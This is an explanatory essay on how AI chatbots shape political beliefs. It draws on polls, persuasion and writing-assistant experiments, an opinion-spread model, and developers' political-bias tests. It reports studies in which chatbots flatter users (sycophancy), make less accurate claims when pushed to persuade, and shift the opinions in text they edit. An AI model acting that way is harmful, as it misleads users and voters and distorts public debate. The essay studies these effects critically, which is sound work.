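# Civil-society institutions as a check on the epistemic power of AI systems

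## What is the epistemic power of AI systems, and who could check it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces new text. Companies build chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on these models. People ask chatbots what is in the news, whether a rumour is true and what a politician has promised, and search engines now often show an LLM's summary above their links. The companies behind these products therefore have some epistemic power, the ability to shape what other people believe, notice, doubt or treat as settled.

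That kind of power is much older than computers. An essay in the Texas Law Review, *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, uses Pluto as an example. Astronomers classed it as a planet and later demoted it, and everyone else accepted both decisions without investigating the question themselves.

Epistemic power overlaps with persuasion but is broader, because persuasion involves trying to move someone towards a view. A chatbot that leaves one candidate's record out of a comparison may change what a reader thinks even if nobody tried to persuade them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement. It weakens what the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls epistemic agency, a person's control over their beliefs and over how they form and revise them. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Grabina, 2023) summarises his argument.

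A plain error differs from a slant, which is a consistent tendency for answers to favour one side of a disputed question, measured against a stated standard. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that when testers asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. A voter who trusted the answer could have missed the chance to register, but the mistake favoured no party.

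Influence can also do good. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls the persuasiveness of LLMs "not inherently good or bad", because the net effect depends on how the information compares with what people would otherwise have read. It cites a study in which chatbots slightly reduced false beliefs about election fraud by supplying specific contrary facts, and an experiment in which LLMs improved people's political knowledge as much as Google Search did. Treating every change of belief as damage would count these results as harms.

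### From training data to the screen

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether a proposed cap on property tax is a good idea. The developer's choices affect the answer at five points, and Metaxa and Engler stress that companies make such choices whether they intend to or not.

The earliest is the training data. If the company has collected a lot of commentary on tax caps from national think-tanks and very little from the school districts that depend on the tax, the model will have more material for one side of the argument. Such gaps are hard to measure. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, the information scientist Elise Silva put women's share of the writing in the data behind earlier versions of ChatGPT at perhaps 26%, and said the estimate had been difficult. In the same interview, the media scholar John Wihbey added that models learn from the human past, so they may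 handle badly the issues that are only now emerging in public debate.

Post-training is the later stage, in which the developer shapes how a model answers and decides whether the voter gets a verdict, a survey of arguments or a refusal. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which exposure to diverse viewpoints at this stage led models to summarise several positions instead of taking one. They also show that companies' aims differ. Anthropic seeks "political even-handedness", OpenAI mainly pursues objectivity, and Meta's Llama team wanted its model to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. These aims could produce different answers about the tax cap. If economists largely agreed about one of its effects, a model trained to articulate both sides might still give them equal space, while one trained for objectivity might not.

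Developers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation and that the user usually does not see. One added line telling the model to give no opinions on ballot measures could change the answer for every voter overnight. Metaxa and Engler report that companies disclose such changes inconsistently. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a similar change in ChatGPT's responses to Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia. It had once flatly refused to discuss politics with him, but in September 2026 it agreed to compare candidates by criteria he chose. A user in his position cannot tell whether the company has replaced the model, rewritten the instructions or done neither, since LLM answers also vary by chance.

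Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the developer decides how the search tool picks its sources. For a question about the tax cap, it might retrieve the county's cost estimate, the campaign's website, or a local newspaper that allows it access. Candidates with longer public records get fuller answers. In Johnson's session, ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions on immigration in some detail but had less on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and acknowledged the gap. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases might result.

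The last point is the product around the model, including its interface and memory. The company decides whether links appear beside each claim or behind a button. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to store facts about a user across conversations, and its main rivals have copied the feature. A voter who once mentioned owning rental flats might read first about landlords' savings, while a teacher next door reads first about the school budget, and both answers could be accurate. Memory can also increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Batista worries that a person may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

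This outer layer complicates testing. After the Michigan result, Anthropic's spokesman told NPR that the testers had partly used an API, which lets software query a model automatically, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The testers replied that they had compared the API with the web version and found similar results. Even if the testers are right about Claude, a finding about a model may not hold for the product that the public uses.

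### How many people ask

Metaxa and Engler write that LLM output regularly reaches billions of people through chatbots and search engines, and they cite a study in which LLM use made up 2.9% of all time spent online. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use a chatbot daily. The full report on that survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), found that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% use them to get news.

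Politics is a smaller part of this, though estimates vary by poll. In a March 2026 poll cited by Metaxa and Engler, 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally, and 39% said they had used it at least rarely to understand politics. In a February poll they also cite, 39% of voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections. But *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, found that only 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections.

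Much of the gap comes from how much use pollsters require before they count someone as getting news from AI. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 4% of adults often got news from chatbots, 15% sometimes, 20% rarely and 61% never. The same survey could therefore be reported as showing 4%, 19% or 39% use. A Gallup poll from May, reported in Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), shows a similar spread. In that poll, 7% relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount, and 57% did not use it for news at all. That leaves around 43% who used it to some degree, close to the 46% in Metaxa and Engler's collection.

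The two surveys also differ in that one measured planned use and the other current use. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of voters in February planned to seek out information from chatbots, while Pew's 8% covers people who said in October that they were already doing so.

Other people get political information from chatbots without looking for it. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans get and trust political information*, analysed an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans. About two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, but only a third of those had used chatbots to find it. That is roughly 7% of adults, near Pew's figure, although Shin asked about a single week and Pew about the election year.

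A Rainey Center survey fits less well. Anchorchange's *voters are using ai to fact check* reports that just 9% of voters in the survey had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. A question about any past use should produce a high number. One guess is that the mention of voting made respondents think only of the ballot.

The growth in people's use of AI for news is clearer than its extent. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) shows the use of chatbots for news rising from 6% to 11% since 2024. Polls about chatbots miss some exposure to AI. People who read an AI summary above their search results may not think of it as asking a chatbot, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles.

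Most of the 8% use chatbots to check other sources, although few Americans say they trust chatbots for political information. In the October survey, 76% of this group wanted to know where candidates stood, 71% were checking the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Only 12% of Shin's respondents trusted political information from chatbots most of the time or more, compared with 37% for traditional media. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) reports that a third of those who got news from chatbots found it difficult to tell what was true there, and another 42% could not say whether it was easy or difficult.

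### Platforms, agents and rights

The Texas Law Review essay treats epistemic power as relational. A platform's authority is weak, proxy or strong depending on who else holds authority in the same place. Platforms in China have weak authority because the state decides what counts as settled. Facebook had strong authority in Myanmar, where users had few other sources of information. Platforms have proxy authority when they rely on another institution's authority, as social media companies relied on the World Health Organization's during the COVID-19 pandemic.

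A chatbot can move between these positions within a day. It borrows authority when it cites a state budget office to answer the tax question, and holds more of its own when it gives an unsourced summary to a voter whose county has lost its newspaper. Several voters told NPR that they rely on chatbots for down-ballot races, which get less news coverage, so national averages may understate chatbots' influence in the contests where it is greatest. The essay also points out that social media and search show many sources in some order, whereas a chatbot merges them into one output. The reader can then no longer see which sources disagreed.

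Legal scholars disagree about what epistemic authority is for. Brian Leiter argues that an authority makes people's beliefs more likely to be true than they would otherwise be. The essay builds on his work but replies that some groups have good reasons to distrust expert institutions that excluded them or experimented on them. On Leiter's view, anyone checking AI systems mostly needs to be right, while on the essay's view they must also give people who distrust experts a reason to listen.

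Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, focus more on the system than on the company. They define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals, such as gaining information or avoiding error, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the epistemic environment around it. The definition leaves aside whether software can hold justified beliefs, because they think what matters for safety is the effect on people and other agents. A chatbot that answers the tax question on request hardly meets the first condition. A system that followed the county's finances for months, chose what counted as news and published briefings would meet both. One possible role they list is the archivist, an agent that reorganises stores of knowledge and so influences what later generations can find. An audit of typed questions and answers would miss that kind of power. They also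 warn that human review of AI work could decline as such agents take over the production of knowledge.

From Finland comes an approach that begins with the citizen. Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, a memorandum for the innovation fund Sitra, adapt a framework by the communication scholar Hannu Nieminen, who holds that democracies should treat information and understanding as civic rights. Their version has four:

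- access to relevant and truthful information about AI development and use
- the competence to understand AI's possibilities and problems, and to protect one's own or society's interests
- participation in public debate and decisions about AI's values, direction and effects
- freedom to form opinions about AI without coercion or manipulation by those who hold the most epistemic power

These rights entitle the voter to learn how the chatbot arrives at its answer on the tax cap, but not to a correct answer. They also depend on someone acting on them, since few voters would study a system prompt even if the company published it.

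### The outside checkers

An outside checker is any auditor, newsroom, research group, campaign group or public body that examines an AI system without belonging to its developer.

Independent auditors test a system against a stated standard. Their basic tool is the output audit, in which they put controlled questions to the system and analyse the answers. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test that produced the Michigan answer, and States United's *AI and Elections* describes a similar test of ChatGPT and Google AI using common voter questions.

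Journalists find cases that matter to the public, put them to the company and publish its reply. NPR did this with the Michigan answer.

Researchers establish whether a pattern holds and how it affects people. Through their project AI Watchman, Metaxa and Engler ask AI systems the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. This is longitudinal monitoring, which means repeating the same output audit at short intervals over a long time and keeping every answer. An influence study measures how a system changes people's beliefs or choices, not only what it outputs. For much of this work, researchers want usage data, the records of what people ask AI systems and what answers they get. Companies hold most of this data, but users can give researchers their own, a practice called data donation.

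Public bodies include regulators, courts, parliaments and state research funders. They are not civil society in the strict sense, which covers associations independent of the state, but they belong among the checkers because they have powers that the others lack. According to the Texas Law Review essay, platforms rarely discuss the algorithms that hold users' attention unless courts or regulators make them. Legislators can also create a safe harbour, a legal promise that nobody will punish good-faith research, and a company can make the same promise by contract. Companies sometimes don't act on outside findings until official bodies take them up. Facebook at first ignored warnings from civil society about its role in the Myanmar genocide, and responded once the international press and the United Nations had taken them up.

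But governments have their own interest in what people believe. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case before the US Supreme Court, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to restrict lawful speech about COVID-19. An authority that can make a developer open its records may also be able to press the developer to change the answer about the property tax, and it would have a particular reason to do so if it had proposed the tax.

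## Can individual users protect themselves?

Outside checking costs money, and a public body with power over an AI company can abuse it. Things would be simpler if people could protect themselves by reading chatbots' answers critically and checking whatever matters. The argument that they cannot do this alone has four premises:

1. A user sees only the answers she gets herself.
2. She consults a chatbot about things she does not know, so she cannot verify what it tells her.
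3. Knowing that a system is biased does not remove its effect on her.
4. Some of the harm is collective, and one careful user does not prevent it.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should doubt that advising users to be careful could be the main defence. But one premise could be false even if the rest are true, and some have much better evidence than others.

### What a user can learn from her own answers

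Suppose the voter who asked about the property tax cap puts five political questions to the same chatbot. On disputed questions, 60% of its answers lean towards one side and 40% towards the other. The chance that at least four of her five answers lean towards the favoured side is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or 0.34. With an even-handed system it would be 6/32, or 0.19. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the chatbot was slanted, getting at least four such answers should raise her estimate to about 64%. This is weak evidence at most, and two-thirds of the people who put five questions to the slanted system would not get even that.

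A common statistical standard asks for a test that wrongly accuses a fair system 5% of the time and catches the unfair one 80% of the time. To tell 60% from 50% by that standard, she needs this many answers:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

At five questions a week, that takes about nine months. A 55% lean would take about 780 answers, or three years, to detect. An 80% lean would show in about 20 answers, so a user who kept count could catch crude propaganda within a month.

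These figures understate the difficulty, because they assume that she can judge the lean of each answer impartially and that the company does not change the system for nine months. An answer slanted towards her own side may look balanced to her. She would also miss some slants however many answers she counted. If a chatbot's memory leads it to show a landlord one set of facts and a teacher another, each of them could collect a thousand answers and see nothing odd.

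People also miss slants much stronger than 60%. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue one side. The assistant changed the opinions in their posts and those they reported in a survey afterwards.

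Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several members of that team then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the results, which appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read the AI's arguments as a list before they started. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group, a bigger effect than the list had. The shift appeared even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most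 said it had not influenced them.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. Suggestions appeared when writers paused, typically for two seconds, and often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. They then judged the suggestion instead of thinking of a point themselves. They felt in full control throughout because they could, in principle, always edit the text.

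So the first premise holds firmly for moderate slants, and in practice for some blatant ones too, because hardly any users tally the answers they get. Users can overcome this by pooling their answers. Thirty-nine people with five answers each would together have enough data to detect the 60% lean. But somebody would have to collect the answers and judge them all by one standard, which would amount to a small output audit.

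### Depending on a source one cannot check

The classic statement of the second premise is John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). The philosopher argued that a person can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without having the expert's reasons herself. People can do no better for much of what they believe, and someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with worse-founded beliefs. The voter can look up the date of the ballot, but to check a forecast of how the tax cap would affect school budgets, she would need to know how the county assesses property and how earlier caps turned out. If she already knew all that, she would have had little reason to ask.

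In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects the view that people should simply replace their own reasons with the verdict of an AI system that outperforms them, which is defended on the grounds that mixing in a less reliable judgement lowers accuracy. He objects partly because AI systems lack the signs by which people recognise a failing expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This claim seems too strong for chatbots, since ChatGPT told Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter, that it had less information on one of his Senate candidates.

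Lange's alternative is that people defer by default but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system
- evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

A voter can sometimes spot a disagreement herself by checking the chatbot's answer against what the county's budget office says. She may also have information the chatbot lacks, such as that her school has already cut its staff. But she cannot validate a system or establish that its errors recur, so even Lange's careful user needs somebody else to have tested it.

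Users may also face more claims than they can easily check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Under that instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation on average, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, but a participant who spent two minutes checking each of 25 claims would need another fifty minutes. She would have reason to check them, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An ordinary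 chatbot isn't instructed to persuade and may make fewer claims, but checking claims still takes longer than producing them.

Lateral reading, a technique that takes less effort, involves leaving a page to see what other sources say about its credibility. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* describes it as successful in helping web users tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. It works less well on a chatbot's answer, which merges many sources and may not show which claim came from where. It also does little to reveal omissions. If the chatbot gives five true facts in favour of the cap and leaves out the two best ones against it, checking those five facts will find no errors.

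Patients, newspaper readers and people who hire roofers also depend on experts in the way Hardwig describes. They accept this because others, such as medical boards, rival newspapers and building inspectors, check the experts' work. His argument therefore gives no reason to avoid chatbots as such. It applies strongly to specialised claims and selective answers, but only weakly to dates or quotations that anyone can look up.

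### How far a conversation moves people

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use many facts moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to it remained a month later.

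Giving the models people's attitudes, and in some versions their age, gender and party, made them more persuasive by only 0.43 points on average, and always by less than one point. Users who follow the popular advice to switch off a chatbot's memory and tell it nothing about themselves may protect their privacy, but they remove very little of its power to persuade.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and people. In conversations about ten UK policy issues, AI systems shifted their partners' views 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues, and had been paid to research them for an average of eight hours. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more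 than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The 2026 experiments also suggest that users might get some protection by asking for short answers. The debaters took roughly 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost 4.2 points of its effect and did no better than debaters who had returned after extra coaching. But the researchers imposed these limits themselves, and they slowed the replies as well as shortening them, so nobody knows how much brevity alone would do.

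### Warnings and training

Williams-Ceci's team expected warnings to help, since similar measures had worked against misinformation. In their second experiment, they recorded the opinions of 1,097 people. Weeks later, participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers told some of them about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning would have to appear next to the suggestions while people were writing.

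In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 participants to each describe a real conflict with another person to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The plainest read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

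The table shows each banner's effect relative to no banner, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), with 95% confidence intervals for the two outcomes that measure influence. A banner that worked would lower people's belief that they were in the right and raise their intention to repair the relationship.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Its perceived objectivity | Belief that one was in the right | Intention to repair the relationship |
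|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label only | no significant change | no significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Warning plus harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the chatbot without changing its influence on them. That is slightly stronger than their results support. A large effect on influence is very unlikely, but the labels may have had a small one that the experiment was too small to confirm. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15, and only two of the six intervals clearly did, both for repair intentions. People's belief that they were right also fell by 0.08 or 0.09, not much less than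 the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity, though only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The experiment covered personal conflicts, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings also failed to stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

Warnings do no better when users would object to what the AI is doing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated the AI-assisted writers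 as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they did not want a tool to make their politics look more extreme.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. One version warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The pop-up had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. This is weaker evidence for the third premise than it looks, because the writers may have understood the warning and decided that clearer prose was worth the risk. People who knowingly accept that trade-off have not failed to protect themselves, although they may still mislead their readers.

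One kind of warning did make an AI system less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party, and had seen a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of its politicians, agreement fell by only 0.86. The warning removed 28% of the effect (95% interval 16% to 40%). A vaguer message, about biases that AI companies try to correct, reduced the effect by significantly less. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote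 more and argued back.

This refutes the third premise as it stands, since knowing or believing that a system is biased removed part of its effect. But it offers users little reassurance. Democrats read that the system favoured Republican sources and Republicans read the reverse, so the warning worked whether or not it was true. It also made a correction that most economists would endorse less persuasive. Partisan suspicion makes people harder to persuade in general, and a politician could stir it up against an accurate chatbot as easily as against a biased one.

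Training might achieve more than a banner because it can teach people what to do, but the evidence so far is thin and not encouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy intervention did not reduce people's over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. They also suggest that learning a little about how a system works may give people a false sense of understanding and lead them to rely on the system more. The article on health information reports mixed results from older training in media and digital literacy, some of which did not carry over into real situations. A proper school course could still help, since it involves far more work than a single session.

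A fair version of the third premise is that knowing about a bias usually leaves most of its effect in place. Good evidence supports this version, at least for single sessions with warnings written by researchers.

### What one careful user cannot prevent

People who never use AI writing tools still read what others write with them. Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to another 8,798 readers, who trusted the AI-assisted writers more. The more the AI's writing distorted the writers' views, the more it persuaded these readers. They had not been careless, since they had only read what looked like another person's opinion.

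In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues work out how such edits could spread. They first asked nine LLMs to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the author's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, mostly in similar directions. Google's Gemma, for instance, made posts more supportive on every topic except atheism, where it made them less supportive. The researchers then added an AI editor to Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's standard model of opinion in social networks.

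In the model, each person's opinion is a number between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At each step, person *i* updates hers as follows:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · f(x_j(t))

Here x_i(0) is her initial opinion, and λ_i is her stubbornness, the weight she keeps on that opinion. The remaining weight goes to her neighbours, and W_ij is neighbour *j*'s share of it. The function f represents the AI's editing. Neighbour *j* believes x_j, but everyone else sees f(x_j). In the simplest case, f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν, so each edit pulls an opinion towards a fixed point ν, more strongly when m is smaller.

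Take a large network in which everyone starts at 0.45, slightly against the tax cap, and has a stubbornness of 0.2. Let m be 0.9 and ν be 0.7. Editing everyone's first post shifts the average visible opinion by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.45), or 0.025. But people respond to the edited posts, the AI edits what they write next, and the shift builds up. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that, when everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion is the one-off shift multiplied by

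(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In this example the multiplier is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9. The average settles near 0.52, so a public that leaned slightly against the cap now leans slightly in favour of it.

Suppose one person refuses to use the tool. She also ends up near 0.52, because her neighbours' edited posts still move her and her refusal changes only what they see from her. If she tripled her stubbornness to 0.6, she would end up at about 0.49, but she would also be discounting what her neighbours really think, and the average would hardly move.

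The team also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using functions estimated from Gemma's edits. When 60% of users adopted the tool, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. That is the highest ratio across many settings, and the total shift could still be small because the one-off effect is small.

The result depends heavily on how easily people change their opinions. At a stubbornness of 0.5, the multiplier in the example drops to 0.9, meaning the network slightly dampens the AI's effect. The simulations also assume that people who adopt the tool use it for every post and publish what it gives them, that readers take edited posts at face value, and that no campaign or news story interferes. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that a large study of users on a real platform would be needed to connect the model to the real world. LinkedIn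 has since dropped its post-improvement tool, which was one of their main examples.

The fourth premise doesn't depend on this model. A voter who has seen through every slanted answer still pays the tax that less careful voters chose. The premise is hard to deny in principle, but the size of the collective effect is so far a theoretical estimate.

### The case for trusting users

Even if nearly all of these findings are right, they could exaggerate the danger to individual users. The participants were mostly paid volunteers who discussed topics the researchers gave them, often with a system instructed to change their minds. Outside a study, nobody assigns voters these conversations. Few Americans told Pew that they were using chatbots for election information, and those who do also hear from campaigns, relatives and local papers. Around three-fifths of the effect in the 2025 experiments had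 gone after a month. These are good reasons to expect smaller effects in ordinary use, though repeated exposure could work the other way, and Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term effects. Studies outside the laboratory are needed to find out.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more generally that people are hard to fool because they weigh a message against what they already believe and what they know of its source. He argues that most attempts at mass persuasion fail for this reason. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants behaved much as he would predict when they thought the source belonged to the other side. The 2026 experiments seem to fit his argument less well. Among people who had opposed the position they were given, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

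Mercier can reply that people are supposed to change their minds when they hear good arguments, and these participants had heard a great many facts. That seems right, but then the question is whether the facts were true and fairly chosen. A sensible, attentive person responds to evidence, but if someone else has selected it, she can't work out what they left out through good sense alone.

In several of the best-known experiments, researchers also planted the bias themselves. Jakesch and Williams-Ceci instructed their assistants to argue for one side, and Ibrahim instructed a chatbot to flatter. Such experiments show what a developer could do, but reveal little about what current products do. This objection applies less to Röttger's and Tsirtsis's findings, because nobody had told those models to distort anything, and Tsirtsis's had explicit instructions to preserve the author's meaning. But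 these two teams mainly measured the opinions expressed in text, rather than lasting changes in what users believe.

The most important objection to making users more guarded is that a public that distrusted every chatbot would be harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. In the experiment that Metaxa and Engler cite, chatbots taught people political facts as well as Google Search did. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who had strongly held a mistaken economic belief, 34% of those given no warning abandoned it completely after talking to ChatGPT, compared with 22% of those given the strongest warning.

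A user needs to know which answers to distrust, and general caution can't show her. She can check dates, ask for shorter replies and compare sources, and these habits will catch some errors and the crudest slants. But they won't reveal that a system leans 60% one way on taxes and not at all on schools. In the one experiment where a warning clearly weakened the AI's influence, the researchers had told participants about the bias; the participants had not found it through their own use of ChatGPT.

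## Could developers, competition or a second AI do the job?

Users need someone else to test a chatbot for them, but the company that built it could do that. Rival companies could also expose its faults and win over its customers, or users could have a second AI check its answers. If any of these worked well enough, there would be little need for outside checkers.

### How developers test themselves

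Developers can test a model before release, see what people ask it and correct faults themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed tests of political bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called Paired Prompts. The method combines 150 contested topics with nine kinds of task, such as writing an essay, evaluating evidence or telling a funny story, to make 1,350 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair come from opposite political sides. One might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a property tax cap and the other for an essay against it. The model answers both, and a grader, originally Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. The grader also records whether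 the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

In the first results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. For newer models, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 95% and Sonnet 4.6 96%. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 improved by handling requests more fairly when users asked for funny political stories or asked it to try to win them over. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), Anthropic claimed 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 14 October, but the site could not find the number of prompt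 pairs, the grader or the margin of error.

OpenAI pays more attention to what happens when users are angry. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording, with a neutral version in the middle. GPT-5 thinking, a version of the model that reasons before it answers, then grades each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

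- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Among the older models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

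OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Only a developer could produce that figure, but it is easy to misread because it covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so OpenAI's upper limit would allow about 1.8 million biased responses a week.

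### What a developer's own test cannot settle

The developer chooses what counts as fair. Most of Anthropic's tasks measure whether Claude helps both sides equally well. A model could do this perfectly and still favour the tax cap whenever a voter asked a neutral question about it. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes a test in which models had 30 words to answer each political question. A reporter judged that Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest. The short limit makes balance harder, although Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time. The Post's finding and Anthropic's scores of 95% or more could both be right, because they measure different things.

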